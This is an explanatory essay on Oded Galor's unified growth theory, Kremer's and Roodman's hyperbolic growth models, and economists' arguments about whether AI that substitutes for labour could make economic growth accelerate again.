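# Galor's unified growth theory and the question of an AI-driven change in economic growth

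## Growth regimes in history and why they matter to forecasts about AI

Unified growth theory, developed mainly by the economist Oded Galor since the late 1990s, is an attempt to explain economic development over all of human history with one model. In particular, it is meant to explain why living standards stayed nearly flat for thousands of years and then rose and kept rising. Galor divides the past into growth regimes, which are long periods in which output, population and income per person follow one stable pattern. The pattern changed around 1800, first in Western Europe, and several writers on artificial intelligence now ask whether it could change again. If machines took over most work, including research, the current regime of about 2% growth a year might end, as the earlier regime of near-zero growth did.

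### The record up to about 1800

Galor's *Unified Growth Theory* (2025), a survey article with the same title as an earlier book, gives population figures starting from the beginnings of farming. The doubling times in the last column are calculated from these figures.

| Date | World population | Average time to double since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 2.4 million | – |
| 1 CE | 188 million | about 1,600 years |
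| 1000 | 295 million | about 1,500 years |
| 1500 | nearly 500 million | about 650 years |
| 1800 | nearly 1 billion | about 300 years |

The early figures are necessarily rough, but the overall rise, some 400-fold, is far too large to be an artefact.

Income per person, by contrast, showed no sustained growth before about 1800. Galor and Weil (1997) collected the evidence from economic historians in *Population, Technology, and Growth*. Real wages in England were about the same in 1800 as in 1300. In China, they were lower at the end of the eighteenth century than at the start of the first century. Angus Maddison estimated that output per person in Europe did not grow between 500 and 1500.

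The Malthusian epoch is the period before about 1800, when better technology raised population and left income per person near its old level. Thomas Malthus, for whom it is named, described the mechanism in 1798. A new crop or tool gives people more to eat, so more children are born and fewer die. Because the amount of land stays the same, each extra worker adds less to the harvest than the one before, and income per person falls back until population stops growing. In the standard example, Ireland, the potato let the population grow enormously in the century before the Great Famine but left the Irish no better off. Chinese farmers likewise got much higher yields per acre than most others but still lived close to subsistence.

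### What changed

In the two centuries since, world income per person has risen fourteen-fold, by Galor's extrapolation from the Maddison Project's historical data, and life expectancy has more than doubled. Income growth averaged only about 1.3% a year, but it followed a thousand years of zero growth.

Growth was already rising before 1800, so that date is only a convenient dividing line. Total output in Western Europe grew by 0.3% a year between 1500 and 1700 and by 0.6% between 1700 and 1820. Population growth absorbed about two-thirds of the increase in both periods, so income per person grew by only 0.1% a year and then by 0.2%. Galor and Weil treat these generations as living under a separate, post-Malthusian regime, in which people were getting slightly richer and still responded to higher income by having larger families.

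The demographic transition, the lasting fall in birth rates that followed industrialisation, finally broke the link between rising incomes and faster population growth. In England, annual births per thousand women of childbearing age fell from about 154 in the 1870s to 109 in the first decade of the twentieth century. Incomes rose throughout this period, which by Malthus's reasoning should have increased births. In Western Europe, population growth equalled 40% of output growth between 1820 and 1870, but 20% between 1929 and 1990. The rest of the growth in output raised income per person.

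Over the same generations, parents and governments invested far more in each child's human capital, the skills and education that make a person more productive. People born in England and Wales in the first years of the nineteenth century averaged 2.3 years of schooling, and those born around 1900 averaged 9.1. Galor's theory ties this rise to the fall in births, and that connection is much of why the theory is relevant to AI.

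The resulting regime is balanced growth, which means growth at a constant percentage rate. The usual example is the United States, where growth has stayed at roughly 2% a year for 150 years, according to growth economist Charles Jones's 2026 essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reproduces Jones's graph of income per person since 1870, which shows the economy departing from a 2% line during the Great Depression and the wartime recovery, then returning to it. At that rate, income doubles every 35 years and grows nearly twentyfold over 150 years.

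### Constant growth and accelerating growth

Balanced growth is exponential. However large the economy gets, the percentage rate stays put and every doubling takes as long as the last.

In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises with the size of what is growing, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 400 years, the next 200, the next 100 and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into 800 years, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. No real economy can follow it that far, so growth must depart from the pattern before then.

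From the year 1000 on, the population table shows roughly hyperbolic growth, with doubling times of 650 years and then 300. The first millennium barely fits this pattern, because population grew almost as slowly as it had in the previous ten thousand years. Michael Kremer and David Roodman nonetheless built hyperbolic models of the long record. The starting date strongly affects what a forecaster expects from AI. Someone who starts in 1870 sees steady 2% growth and wants a strong reason to forecast anything else, while the record from 10,000 BCE shows a long acceleration, which leaves the forecaster to explain why recent growth has been steady.

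### Galor and the development of the theory

Galor, an Israeli-American economist born in 1953, teaches at Brown University and edits the *Journal of Economic Growth*. He argued that the growth theory of the 1980s and 1990s started too late in history. The models of Robert Solow, Paul Romer and others describe economies that already grow steadily. They don't explain how any country reached that point, and most leave out birth rates, which did much to hold incomes down before 1800. Economists could use one model for stagnation and another for growth, but neither would explain the transition between them. Galor compares this to astronomy before Copernicus, which described each part well but didn't fit the parts into a single system.

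Galor's paper with David Weil, drafted in 1997 and published in the *American Economic Review* in 2000, presented a single model in which an economy stays in Malthusian stagnation for a very long time and then escapes without an outside shock. The name "unified growth theory" came later, in a 2005 handbook chapter that Galor had circulated in draft as *From Stagnation to Growth* (2004). He followed it with a technical book, *Unified Growth Theory*, in 2011 and a book for general readers, *The Journey of Humanity*, in 2022.

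Galor's emphasis has changed little since. Philippe Aghion, Peter Howitt and Joel Mokyr won the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for explaining growth driven by innovation. Galor responded in *Engines of Growth and Inequality in the Wealth of Nations* (2026), arguing that their work fits rich countries at the technological frontier, but that innovation alone had never been enough to get a country there. Pre-industrial societies also made major inventions, but population growth offset most of the gains. In his view, the hard part for most societies was creating the conditions for schooling and smaller families.

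### How the history reached the AI debate

People who worry about advanced AI already commonly used economic growth to measure "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to something far beyond it. Matthew Barnett thought they did so without knowing much about what makes economies grow, and began a series on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a main subject, to fill the gap. Barnett planned to cover standard textbook growth models, then Galor's theory, then the link from both to AI. Part of the attraction was an analogy with industrialisation. Nations had been about equally poor until some of them industrialised first, and Barnett suggested that a sudden, local AI takeoff could likewise be defined as extremely uneven growth. In the preface, Barnett also asked whether AI differs at all from earlier technologies in its ability to speed up growth, a question that any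 use of this history has to address.

Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia who by 2026 was also at the research institute of the AI company Anthropic, has made the most explicit comparison. His *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) contains one equation for each of three ages, and in each equation output Y depends on the level of technology A and two inputs.

- Malthusian age: Y = A·F(T, L), where T is land and L is labour. Land is fixed, and people multiply until they reach subsistence.
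- Industrial age: Y = A·F(K, L), where K is capital such as machines and factories. Capital can be built up without limit, and labour is now the scarce input.
- Age of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any cognitive task a person can): Y = A·F(K, L + M), where M stands for computing power and robots that can replace workers one for one.

The comparison depends on which input is scarce. In the first age, land limited output, so an additional worker was worth little. Industrialisation made labour the scarce input, and wages in advanced countries rose about twentyfold. If machines can do whatever workers do, labour can be manufactured and would no longer be scarce. Korinek infers that output will grow faster, because labour and capital can then both accumulate and AI can also speed up research. Wages would eventually fall as machines became plentiful. Korinek answers the objection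 that people will always keep some comparative advantage by pointing to horses, which kept theirs even as the combustion engine destroyed most of their economic value. Output would be so much larger that a small part of the gain could in principle compensate workers, although Korinek expects the politics to be difficult.

Less of this comes from the history than the three equations suggest. The paper assumes that general AI will arrive, with capable robots soon after, and its conclusions follow mainly from putting M next to L. Simulations by Korinek and Donghyun Suh show how much depends on that step. If there is a ceiling on how complex human tasks can be, and AI passes it within twenty years, growth settles at 18% a year and wages collapse before automation is complete. If some harder tasks always remain for people, and automation reaches them only gradually, growth stays near 2% and wages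 keep rising. The passage out of the Malthusian age cannot show which of these assumptions is right.

The first age also complicates the argument, because labour was reproducible then too, and the result was a larger population with the same income per person. Inputs that can multiply bring rapid growth only if nothing important stays fixed, and Korinek lists land and raw materials among the things that will remain scarce. The argument can survive this objection, since farmland held back a peasant economy far more than it would a modern one, but the dispute is then about how much the remaining limits would constrain growth. *Transformative AI* (Korinek, 2026), a keynote for the Bank of England, still uses the same three ages in the same order.

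The economist Philip Trammell and Korinek ask less of the past. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, start from two regularities that Nicholas Kaldor described in 1957: growth in output per person is roughly constant over the long run, and so is the share of income that goes to labour. Modern growth theory takes both as cornerstones. Over a longer span, they point out, constant exponential growth is a recent anomaly. Growth sped up with the Industrial Revolution, and "we have no reason to insist that it cannot accelerate again." They attach no probability to its doing so. Their concern is with the conditions, above all whether machines become a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth without it. If they do, and if the machines themselves keep improving, the robot population might double in one year and triple in the next. (That is faster than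 exponential, though it need not be hyperbolic: a growth rate can climb for ever without the total reaching infinity on any particular date.)

A sceptic could argue from the same record that AI may merely be the next invention that keeps growth from falling, since US growth stayed near 2% while electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet all arrived. One reply, from Trammell and Korinek's framework, is that none of those technologies removed the need for workers. The growth record offers little evidence on whether AI will remove it.

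### Proof that regimes change, or a model of how

Writers in this debate may cite the acceleration in growth around 1800 for either of two purposes. Trammell and Korinek use it to show that a growth regime can end, which it does whatever its cause. It refutes the argument that growth cannot depart from 2% because it has been there for as long as anyone has kept good statistics. It doesn't show when another change would come or how large it would be, and one well-documented case is a poor basis for estimating how often such changes happen. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in a passage quoted in Barnett's preface, counts the adoption of farming as an earlier case, but that brings the total to only two.

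A more ambitious use of this history is to model how growth regimes change, and for that the cause of the change matters a great deal. Kremer's account is that larger populations have more ideas, so a forecaster who accepts it will ask whether AI systems can stand in for additional people. Korinek's account depends on which input is scarce. In Galor's account, faster technical change made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and schooled them longer, and the fall in births let incomes rise.

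In Galor's theory, education became more valuable as economies left the Malthusian epoch, whereas Korinek expects general AI to make much of that human capital obsolete. Both could be true, but then the next change in growth would differ from the last in more than its technology. In the 2025 survey, Galor gave AI a fairly modest role, as a technology that could keep innovation and productivity rising while populations shrink, and recommended investing in a flexible, resilient labour force alongside it.

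## How Galor's theory produces a change of regime

Galor's account of the escape from the Malthusian epoch depends on how parents decide how many children to have and how much to invest in each. Galor and Weil built a simplified model around that decision. It has no capital, nobody owns the land, and each child has a single parent. They argue that adding capital and landowners would make the mathematics intractable without changing the mechanism.

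### What parents choose

Adults divide one unit of time between paid work and raising children. In these equations a prime marks the next generation.

- Preferences: u = c^(1−γ) · (w′nh′)^γ. Parents care about their own consumption c and about what their children could earn in total, which is the number of children n, times the human capital of each h′, times the wage per unit of human capital w′. The weight on children is γ.
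- Time budget: wh·n(a + be′) + c ≤ wh. Every child takes a share a of the parent's time, plus b for each unit of education e′. The parent would earn wh by working all the time. Consumption cannot fall below a subsistence level m.
- Human capital: h′ = h(e′, g′). Education raises it. Faster technological progress g′ lowers it, because what children learn from watching their parents goes out of date, but educated children lose less.
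- Progress: g′ = g(e, L). Technology advances faster when today's workers have more education e and when there are more of them, L.

The assumption about human capital comes from the economist Theodore Schultz. School adds little where farming methods have stayed the same for generations, because children can learn everything they need at home. It becomes more useful when methods keep changing, because farmers then benefit from being able to judge new ones. Galor and Weil cite a study of India's Green Revolution by Andrew Foster and Mark Rosenzweig, who found that technological change raised the return to schooling and that enrolment rose in response.

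The number of births follows from the first two equations. The exponents in the preferences act as shares, so a parent with enough income spends a fraction γ of the time on children and works the rest, which leaves (1 − γ)wh to consume. If that is less than m, the parent has to work longer, and only the fraction 1 − m/wh remains for children. Dividing the time available by the time each child takes gives n:

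- Poor parents, with wh below m/(1 − γ): n = (1 − m/wh) / (a + be′)
- Richer parents: n = γ / (a + be′)

Among poor parents, births rise with income, as Malthus thought. Among richer parents, income has no effect on births. A higher wage lets them afford more children but also makes each hour away from work more expensive, and with these preferences the two effects cancel exactly. The number of births then depends only on how much education parents give each child, and it falls as that amount rises.

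However much time parents give to their children, they choose the level of education e′ that maximises h(e′, g′)/(a + be′), the human capital they produce per unit of time. A little more education is worthwhile as long as it raises a child's human capital by a larger percentage than it raises the time the child takes. Faster progress increases the percentage gain in human capital. Below some threshold rate of progress, that gain is too small and parents provide no education.

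An example with invented numbers illustrates how births can rise and then fall. Let m be 1, γ be 0.25 and a be 0.15. At an income of about 1.18, each parent has one child, so population is constant. At 1.33, each has 1.67 children, and higher income doesn't raise births further. If faster progress then leads parents to educate their children, raising the time spent per child from 0.15 to 0.25, births fall back to one per parent even though nobody's income has fallen.

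In Galor and Weil's model, parents choose to have fewer, better-educated children when technology advances faster, whereas most earlier explanations of the demographic transition relied on the level of parents' income. In their equations, a rich society whose technology stopped advancing would stop educating its children and go back to larger families.

### Leaving a stable equilibrium

The Malthusian epoch was stable because changes in population cancelled any change in income. After the Black Death killed a large part of Europe's population, wages rose, but population then grew faster and the gain eventually disappeared. An economy in which this happens after every disturbance should remain Malthusian.

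Productivity rose gradually in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, as Galor points out, citing the economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley. A large enough shock could move an economy to a different equilibrium, but the gradual rise suggests that the Industrial Revolution was not such a shock. The theory therefore has to explain how an economy can leave a stable equilibrium without a large shock, which sounds like a contradiction.

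Galor explains the change of regime with bifurcation theory, the mathematics of how a system's equilibria appear and disappear as some quantity changes. The Malthusian equilibrium can itself disappear, so the economy does not have to escape it. Population growth slowly brings this about. As in Kremer's model, more people produce more inventions, which support still more people. Technological progress gradually speeds up until it passes the rate at which parents find it worthwhile to educate their children.

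A toy model shows the key step, using numbers chosen for easy arithmetic and not fitted to any economy. In the model, parents provide no education (e = 0) when progress g is at most 0.2, or 20% per generation. Above that, e is 2(g − 0.2), up to a ceiling of 0.5. Progress is g = (0.1 + e)s, where s rises with population.

| s | Progress if nobody is educated | Education needed to escape | Progress at full education |
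|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | escape impossible | not sustainable |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 2.05 | not sustainable | none | 1.23 |

When s is below 0.75, only the low state exists. Even if one generation received full education, it would not generate enough progress to make the same education worthwhile for its children, and schooling would gradually fall to zero. Between 0.75 and 2, both states exist. At s = 1, education would keep rising if a society got it above 0.2, and would otherwise fall back. A society that has always been in the low state stays there.

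As s rises towards 2, the push required to escape shrinks from 0.2 to 0.05 and then to zero. Education remains at zero throughout, so schooling data would show no change. Just past s = 2, progress with no education exceeds 0.2, and parents therefore begin to provide a little education. If s then stays at 2.05, progress in successive generations is 0.205, 0.226, 0.31, 0.65 and 1.23. Most of the change happens in two generations, without an outside event to trigger it.

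Galor and Weil's full model works the same way. They solve for education and progress with population held fixed, then let population grow and shift the solution. The model has one equilibrium when population is small, two stable equilibria when it is moderate, and only the high equilibrium when it is large. They note that a random shock could move an economy to the high equilibrium early, while both exist, but they do not pursue the possibility.

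In the toy case, an economy already in the high state stays there when s drops below 2 and falls back only when s drops below 0.75. After the transition, it could therefore lose more than half of s and keep most of its education. In the full model, too, a shrinking population lowers education and progress gradually at first. Galor and Weil do not firmly predict whether population will grow or shrink in the modern regime.

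The toy case leaves out income. Past the threshold, faster progress makes parents richer, and while they are still near subsistence they spend some of the time this frees on having more children. Population growth therefore accelerates, as it did in Europe after 1700. Parents also spend part of the time on education, so population grows more slowly than technology and income per person begins to rise. Once income passes m/(1 − γ), further increases no longer raise births, and rising education reduces them.

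Galor compares the process to a kettle, in which water heats for a long time with little visible change and then turns to gas at a critical temperature. He calls the economic equivalent a phase transition, a sudden change in an economy's stable state when a slowly growing variable crosses a threshold. The comparison fits the timing better than the cause, because a kettle is heated from outside, while in the theory population and technology reinforce each other. Also, anyone can measure water's boiling point in advance, but nobody has an independent measure of the rate of technological progress at which parents begin to educate their children. Economists infer that rate from the fact that the transition happened.

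### The spread of traits that favour education

In 2002, Galor and Omer Moav developed a second route to the same threshold, which depends on the population's composition rather than its size.

Suppose some parents are slightly more inclined than others to invest in each child, and that children tend to inherit this inclination, through genes or upbringing. After the rise of farming, trade and specialised work made skills more valuable, so these families earned more. In a Malthusian economy, families with more resources raise more surviving children, so the inclination spreads. As it spreads, the population innovates faster, which increases the reward for having it. Eventually progress is fast enough that all parents invest in education, whatever their inclination, and births fall. This loop could in principle cause the transition even if population never grew.

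The level of technology is a third possible driver. Galor and Weil consider a version of their model in which the return to education depends on how advanced technology is, not how fast it is changing. That economy would also take off with a constant population. They prefer their main version because the alternative implies that new technology favoured skilled workers throughout history, whereas parts of the Industrial Revolution replaced them. Still, three different slow variables can produce much the same escape. The bifurcation argument shows that a gradual escape is possible, but historical evidence is needed to determine what drove it.

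### Testing the Malthusian half

The best-supported part of the theory is its account of stagnation. If Malthus was right, places with better land or technology should have had denser populations but not richer people. Quamrul Ashraf and Galor (2011) tested this by comparing countries in the years 1, 1000 and 1500. They measured land productivity and, as a proxy for technology, the number of years since a region took up farming, because they reasoned that early farmers gained a lasting technological lead. Both measures strongly predicted population density, but neither had much effect on income per person.

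The income estimates for these dates are the weak point. They cover far fewer countries than the population estimates, and many are little better than informed guesses, so a real difference in income could have gone undetected. Galor lists other tests that are less affected by this problem, including a study of 17 countries from 900 to 1870 and work within England, China, Germany, Italy, Spain and Scandinavia. These tests support the Malthusian mechanism, but Kremer's theory contains that mechanism too, so none of this evidence helps to show that education ended it.

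### Family size in Quebec

The most detailed evidence on the number and quality of children comes from French settlers in Canada. *The Biocultural Origins of Human Capital Formation* (Galor and Klemp, 2014) uses parish registers covering 471,412 people born between 1572 and 1799 to examine whether the most fertile couples had the most descendants in the long run.

Galor and Klemp looked at the time between a couple's marriage and their first birth. The number of children would have been a misleading measure, because a rich family can afford both more children and better care for each. Couples in Quebec generally began trying for a child when they married, and fewer than 8% of first births came within 35 weeks of the wedding. How soon a couple then conceived depended partly on biology and partly on luck. The researchers compared siblings to remove much of the effect of what families share,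 and adjusted for age at marriage, literacy, place and other differences. They then counted descendants over four generations.

Couples whose first child arrived 65 weeks after the wedding had the most descendants; the median was 53 weeks. Compared with couples whose first child arrived at 38 weeks, the 65-week couples had 0.3 fewer children but 0.6 more grandchildren and 15 more great-great-grandchildren. Their children were more likely to survive, marry and have some education, and they married younger. This is good evidence that a trade-off between the number and quality of children existed in at least one pre-industrial society.

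It is much weaker evidence that a taste for education spread through the population. The 15 additional descendants are only about 5% of the average of 294. Time to first birth was also barely heritable in this sample (0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1), so genetic selection would have changed it very slowly. Culture can spread faster, but the study did not measure whether parents passed on an inclination to educate. The comparison is persuasive because much of the delay before a first birth was luck, but couples who happened to conceive late did not value schooling more as a result.

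Another problem is that the sample includes only people with at least one great-great-grandchild, so it omits lines that died out. If the lines of couples who conceived slowly were more likely to die out, the study's estimate of the advantage of slower conception would be too high.

Quebec was an unusual place as well. Galor and Klemp regard that as a strength, since its settlers, like the first humans to leave Africa, entered territory that could support far more people than had arrived. *The effective family size of immigrant founders predicts their long-term demographic outcome* (2022) confirms that the earliest immigrants thrived in sparsely inhabited country, while many who came later failed to settle because the land was already full. But a shortage of land is the central feature of the Malthusian epoch, so the evidence from Quebec's founders may apply to the first people to reach a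 continent and rather little to English or Chinese villagers in 1500.

Galor also cites a 2024 analysis of ancient DNA that points to a gradual increase in a genetic predisposition towards education among people in Europe and western Asia over the past 9,000 years. The finding is suggestive, but researchers identify the relevant variants from the schooling of people alive today, and no one knows what effect those variants had on Bronze Age farmers.

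### The English evidence

England is the most important test of the theory because industrialisation began there. Gregory Clark and Neil Cummins used English families in the century before 1880 as a natural experiment, since married couples then did little to limit births and family size was largely a matter of chance. If there was a strong trade-off between the number of children and their quality, children with many siblings should have done noticeably worse. Clark and Cummins found that family size had little effect on children's education, occupation or lifespan.

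This matters because, under Galor and Weil's time budget, a couple with an unplanned extra child would have to cut back on the education of the others. Also, if English couples were not controlling their births, they were not choosing the number of children, n, as the model describes.

Timing partly answers this objection. Where parents provide almost no education, an additional child can reduce it very little, so the model predicts a weak trade-off early in the period. English births fell from the 1870s on, when the mechanism should have become powerful. But timing explains only some of the evidence. People born in the early 1850s already averaged 5.2 years of schooling, more than double the average for those born fifty years earlier, so by then an additional child could have reduced schooling substantially.

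Galor points to English records from 1541 to 1851, in which families that invested more in their children had more of them survive to adulthood. This supports the idea that such families had an evolutionary advantage, but it does not directly answer Clark and Cummins, since parents who invested more may also have been healthier or better off. The size of the trade-off in England is still disputed. In *Galor's Unified Growth Theory*, a favourable review of Galor's 2011 book, Collins listed the nature of the trade-off and why England took off before China among the questions the theory had left open.

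### Did early industry need schools?

The other doubt concerns demand for education. The economic historian Joel Mokyr attributes Britain's early lead to closer contact between science and practical work, and to mechanics and instrument makers who could turn a design into a working machine. These craftsmen were a small part of the workforce and learned mostly on the job. Many of the new mills employed children, which would be surprising if industry had a strong need for educated workers.

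Galor (2010), in *Unified Growth Theory and Comparative Development*, places the rise in demand for education in the second phase of industrialisation. The equations allow this because a growing population can speed up progress while education (e) is still zero. On that reading, Mokyr explains where the early inventions came from and Galor explains why their benefits lasted, much as Galor argued in response to the Nobel award.

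The later evidence fits the theory better. In France, where industrialists campaigned for technical education, the share of children aged 5 to 14 in primary school rose from 52% in 1850 to 86% in 1901. But Prussia made schooling compulsory in the eighteenth century, well before it had much industry, largely to unify the state. Parents who sent their children to school were therefore not necessarily responding to technology.

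Galor argues that technology could have raised the demand for educated workers without raising their pay relative to everyone else's, because public schools made education cheaper and increased the supply of educated workers at the same time. That is correct as economics, but it means that a rise in relative pay, one of the cleaner tests of the theory, can't settle the matter. Defenders could also count apprenticeship as education, since e stands for any investment in a child's skills, and Mokyr's mechanics would then be evidence in Galor's favour. But a broader definition makes it harder to say what finding would count against the theory.

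## Hyperbolic growth models and how AI could restart acceleration

In Galor's theory, an economy grows slowly for thousands of years and then shifts to sustained growth. Hyperbolic models cover the same period with the single rule that growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger. This rule accounts for the long acceleration but not for the steady growth of the last century. The fall in birth rates is one explanation for that steady growth, and it is also the basis of an argument that AI could make growth accelerate again.

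### People, ideas and infinity

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, derived the rule from two assumptions. The first, from Malthus, is that population grows until income per person falls back to subsistence. The second is that each person has the same small chance of inventing something, regardless of population size. A population twice as large therefore produces twice as many ideas, and everyone can use each idea at once.

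In the equations, A is technology, p is population, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much extra workers add to output. Land is fixed.

- Income per person: y = A·p^(α−1). With more people on the same land, each gets less.
- Malthus: population adjusts until y equals the subsistence level m, so p = (A/m)^(1/(1−α)). Population therefore grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology.
- Ideas: technology grows at the rate g·p, where g is research productivity per person.
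- Result: population grows at the rate g·p/(1−α), which is proportional to p.

Suppose that one billion people are growing at 0.5% a year. The solution is p = 1/(1 − 0.005t) billion after t years.

| Years from start | Population | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 billion | 0.5% |
| 100 | 2 billion | 1% |
| 150 | 4 billion | 2% |
| 175 | 8 billion | 4% |
| 200 | infinite | infinite |

These numbers are close to the real ones. Using population estimates for 37 dates over the past million years, Kremer found that each additional billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more growth. World population doubled from two billion around 1930 to four billion in the mid-1970s, slightly faster than the 50 years in the table. The next doubling took until 2022, almost twice the 25 years given by the formula.

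Kremer had expected something like this. In the fuller version of the model, population takes time to respond to income, so income rises slowly as technology accelerates. Beyond some income level, richer families have fewer children. Kremer noted that without this demographic transition, the formula would give an infinite population in finite time. In 1960, apparently as a joke, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had extrapolated to that point and dated it to Friday 13 November 2026. By then, population growth had been slowing for more than half a century.

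### The regions cut off by rising seas

A curve fitted to world population can't show that people cause ideas, since both might rise for some other reason. Kremer therefore looked for societies that had been isolated from one another. Around 10,000 BCE, melting ice flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If all five started with similar technology and population densities, the larger regions had more inventors and should have advanced faster.

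| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.001 | 0 |

In 1500, regions with more land had more advanced technology. The Americas had cities and elaborate calendars, Australians were hunter-gatherers, and Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower. The last people on Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If size made no difference, there would be a 1 in 24 chance that the four regions still inhabited fell into this order.

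This evidence is suggestive but covers only four or five cases. A larger landmass also offers more species to domesticate, so size could matter for reasons other than the number of inventors.

The model predicts the order of the regions' population densities better than the densities themselves. To match the Old World's density in 1500, Kremer needed population to affect growth about six times as strongly as in the main estimates, and the prediction for the Americas was still about six times too low. With that stronger effect, the formula also predicts that the Old World's population would have become infinite around 1573.

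### Adding chance to the curve

David Roodman, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, applied the idea to total world output, which Roodman thought a better measure of the capacity to innovate. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) describes the work in plain language. The data run from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE (four million people at a subsistence income of $400 a year) to $73.6 trillion in 2019.

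The technical paper, Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, has a model that is roughly:

growth rate of Y = s·Y^B + δ + random shock

Y is world output, s reflects investment, and δ is a constant drift such as depreciation. Growth is exponential if B is 0 and hyperbolic if B is above 0. In the hyperbolic case, output approaches infinity at a finite date if the economy is large enough for growth to exceed depreciation. Kremer's simple model corresponds to B = 1. Roodman's preferred estimate is 0.55, so a doubling of output raises the growth rate by a little under half.

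The shocks represent plagues, wars and lucky inventions, and their effects carry forward. Among 20 simulated histories starting in 10,000 BCE, one exploded by 3000 BCE, while others had not by 5000 CE. Starting from 2019, the fitted model implies a probability of about 1 in 10^69 that output never explodes, although Roodman had hoped that adding chance would make infinite output possible but not inevitable. The median explosion date is 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either side. That range covers only the uncertainty in estimating the median, not the spread of dates that the shocks produce or the possibility that the model is wrong.

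There are clear signs that it is wrong. When Roodman fitted it only to the data before each date, output in 1820 came out at the 95th percentile of the predictions, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th. Every observation since 1990 was low. Without shocks, a curve with Roodman's values implies growth of about 6% a year in 2019 and more than 8% in 2026. Actual output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is less than 4% a year. (Roodman reposted the technical paper in May 2026, but the text and data are those of 2020, so 2047 is not a new estimate.)

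Roodman reads the prediction of infinite output as a sign of instability, not as something he expects to happen. Suppose an economy has one unit of every input and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, investment doubles labour, capital, skills and technology, so output quadruples. With four times as much to invest, the next generation triples all four, and output rises ninefold, to 36. Robert Solow's growth model avoids this because the growth rates of labour and technology are fixed outside the model. When Roodman let output affect every input, steady growth was almost impossible, and the economy either exploded or decayed.

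In one simulation, Roodman added natural resources that production uses up, and the explosion turned into a collapse. This suggests that long-run growth tends to diverge, and that the predicted infinity marks the point where a factor the model omits becomes dominant. Roodman thinks AI is the most plausible route to another explosion, but the model does not include AI.

### What the fall in births did

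Roodman concedes that richer models such as Galor and Weil's can better explain both the Industrial Revolution and the slower growth since. Those models include the fall in births, which Roodman's single equation leaves out.

In Galor's theory, the fall in births let income per person grow, because population no longer absorbed the gains from new technology. The same fall stopped growth from accelerating in hyperbolic models, because extra output no longer led to more people and therefore more ideas.

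In unified growth theory, the fall in births began modern growth, while in hyperbolic growth models it ended a much longer acceleration. Both can be true, because growth in total output is population growth plus growth in income per person, so income per person can begin to rise steadily just as total output stops accelerating. But the two accounts imply different requirements for a further change in growth.

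*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) dates the break to about 1880, when births fell in the leading economies. For the world as a whole, the break came much later, because population growth did not peak until 1968. The later date fits Roodman's results fairly well, because world output starts to fall steadily behind his model's predictions in 1960.

Another equation is needed to explain why growth then held steady. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, assume that technology (A) grows at a rate proportional to R^λ / A^φ. R is research effort, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and φ measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. For technology to grow at a constant rate, R^λ and A^φ must grow equally fast. If research effort grows at rate n, technology then grows at λn/φ, so faster growth in technology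 requires faster growth in research effort.

US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, but income per person did not obviously grow more slowly, so Roodman doubts that population explains steady growth. The usual answer is that the number of researchers kept rising exponentially. That was possible only because a growing share of people went into research, which depended on the longer schooling at the centre of Galor's theory. That share cannot rise forever, so Davidson considers stagnation as plausible as explosive growth.

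### Making labour accumulable again

Davidson argues that AI could restore the broken link. In the Malthusian epoch, labour was an accumulable input, meaning that its stock rose when output rose. This stopped when births fell. If AI systems can replace workers in both production and research, more output pays for more AI systems, which produce more ideas and more output. Davidson expects this loop to accelerate growth by default because the old one did.

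In the old loop, the additional workers were people who ate the additional output, and income per person stayed low. The additional workers in the new loop would be AI systems, which use computers and electricity, so output per human would rise with total output, although the argument does not establish who would receive it.

Erdil and Besiroglu, of the research group Epoch AI, set out the step in equations. Output is Y = A·L^α·K^(1−α), where L is labour, K is capital and α is 0.7. While all workers are human, births determine L. Once AI can do the work, L follows the same kind of equation as capital:

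- dL/dt = s·f·Y/c − δ₁·L
- dK/dt = s·(1−f)·Y − δ₂·K

Here s is the share of output that people save and invest, f is the fraction of that investment that goes into AI workers, c is the cost of an AI worker, and δ₁ and δ₂ are depreciation rates.

Even if technology never improves, investment can now double both L and K, which doubles output. Growth settles at a constant rate, so output rises exponentially and does not reach infinity in finite time, but the rate can be very high. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that computing equal to one human brain costs about $15,000. At that cost, growth exceeds 30% a year if people save at least a fifth of output. That is an ordinary savings rate, so the result depends mostly on the cost estimate. The estimate assumes that AI software is as efficient as the brain and leaves out robot bodies, whose cost they list as an open question.

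Hyperbolic growth requires technology to improve as well. Erdil and Besiroglu combine all the accumulable inputs, including AI workers, into K and write Y = A·K^β. If investment doubles everywhere, K^β rises by a factor of 2^β. Technology eventually rises by a factor of 2^(λ/φ), since ideas get harder to find as A grows. Output therefore more than doubles if

λ/φ + β > 1

The returns-to-scale condition is that λ/φ + β exceeds 1. If it holds, growth accelerates, and if the sum is below 1, growth fades. The estimate of λ/φ from a study of US productivity is about 0.32, so β has to exceed about 0.68. If copying every factory, computer and worker would double output, β is 1 and the condition holds easily. It still holds if inputs that nobody can increase, such as land, account for less than about 32% of production.

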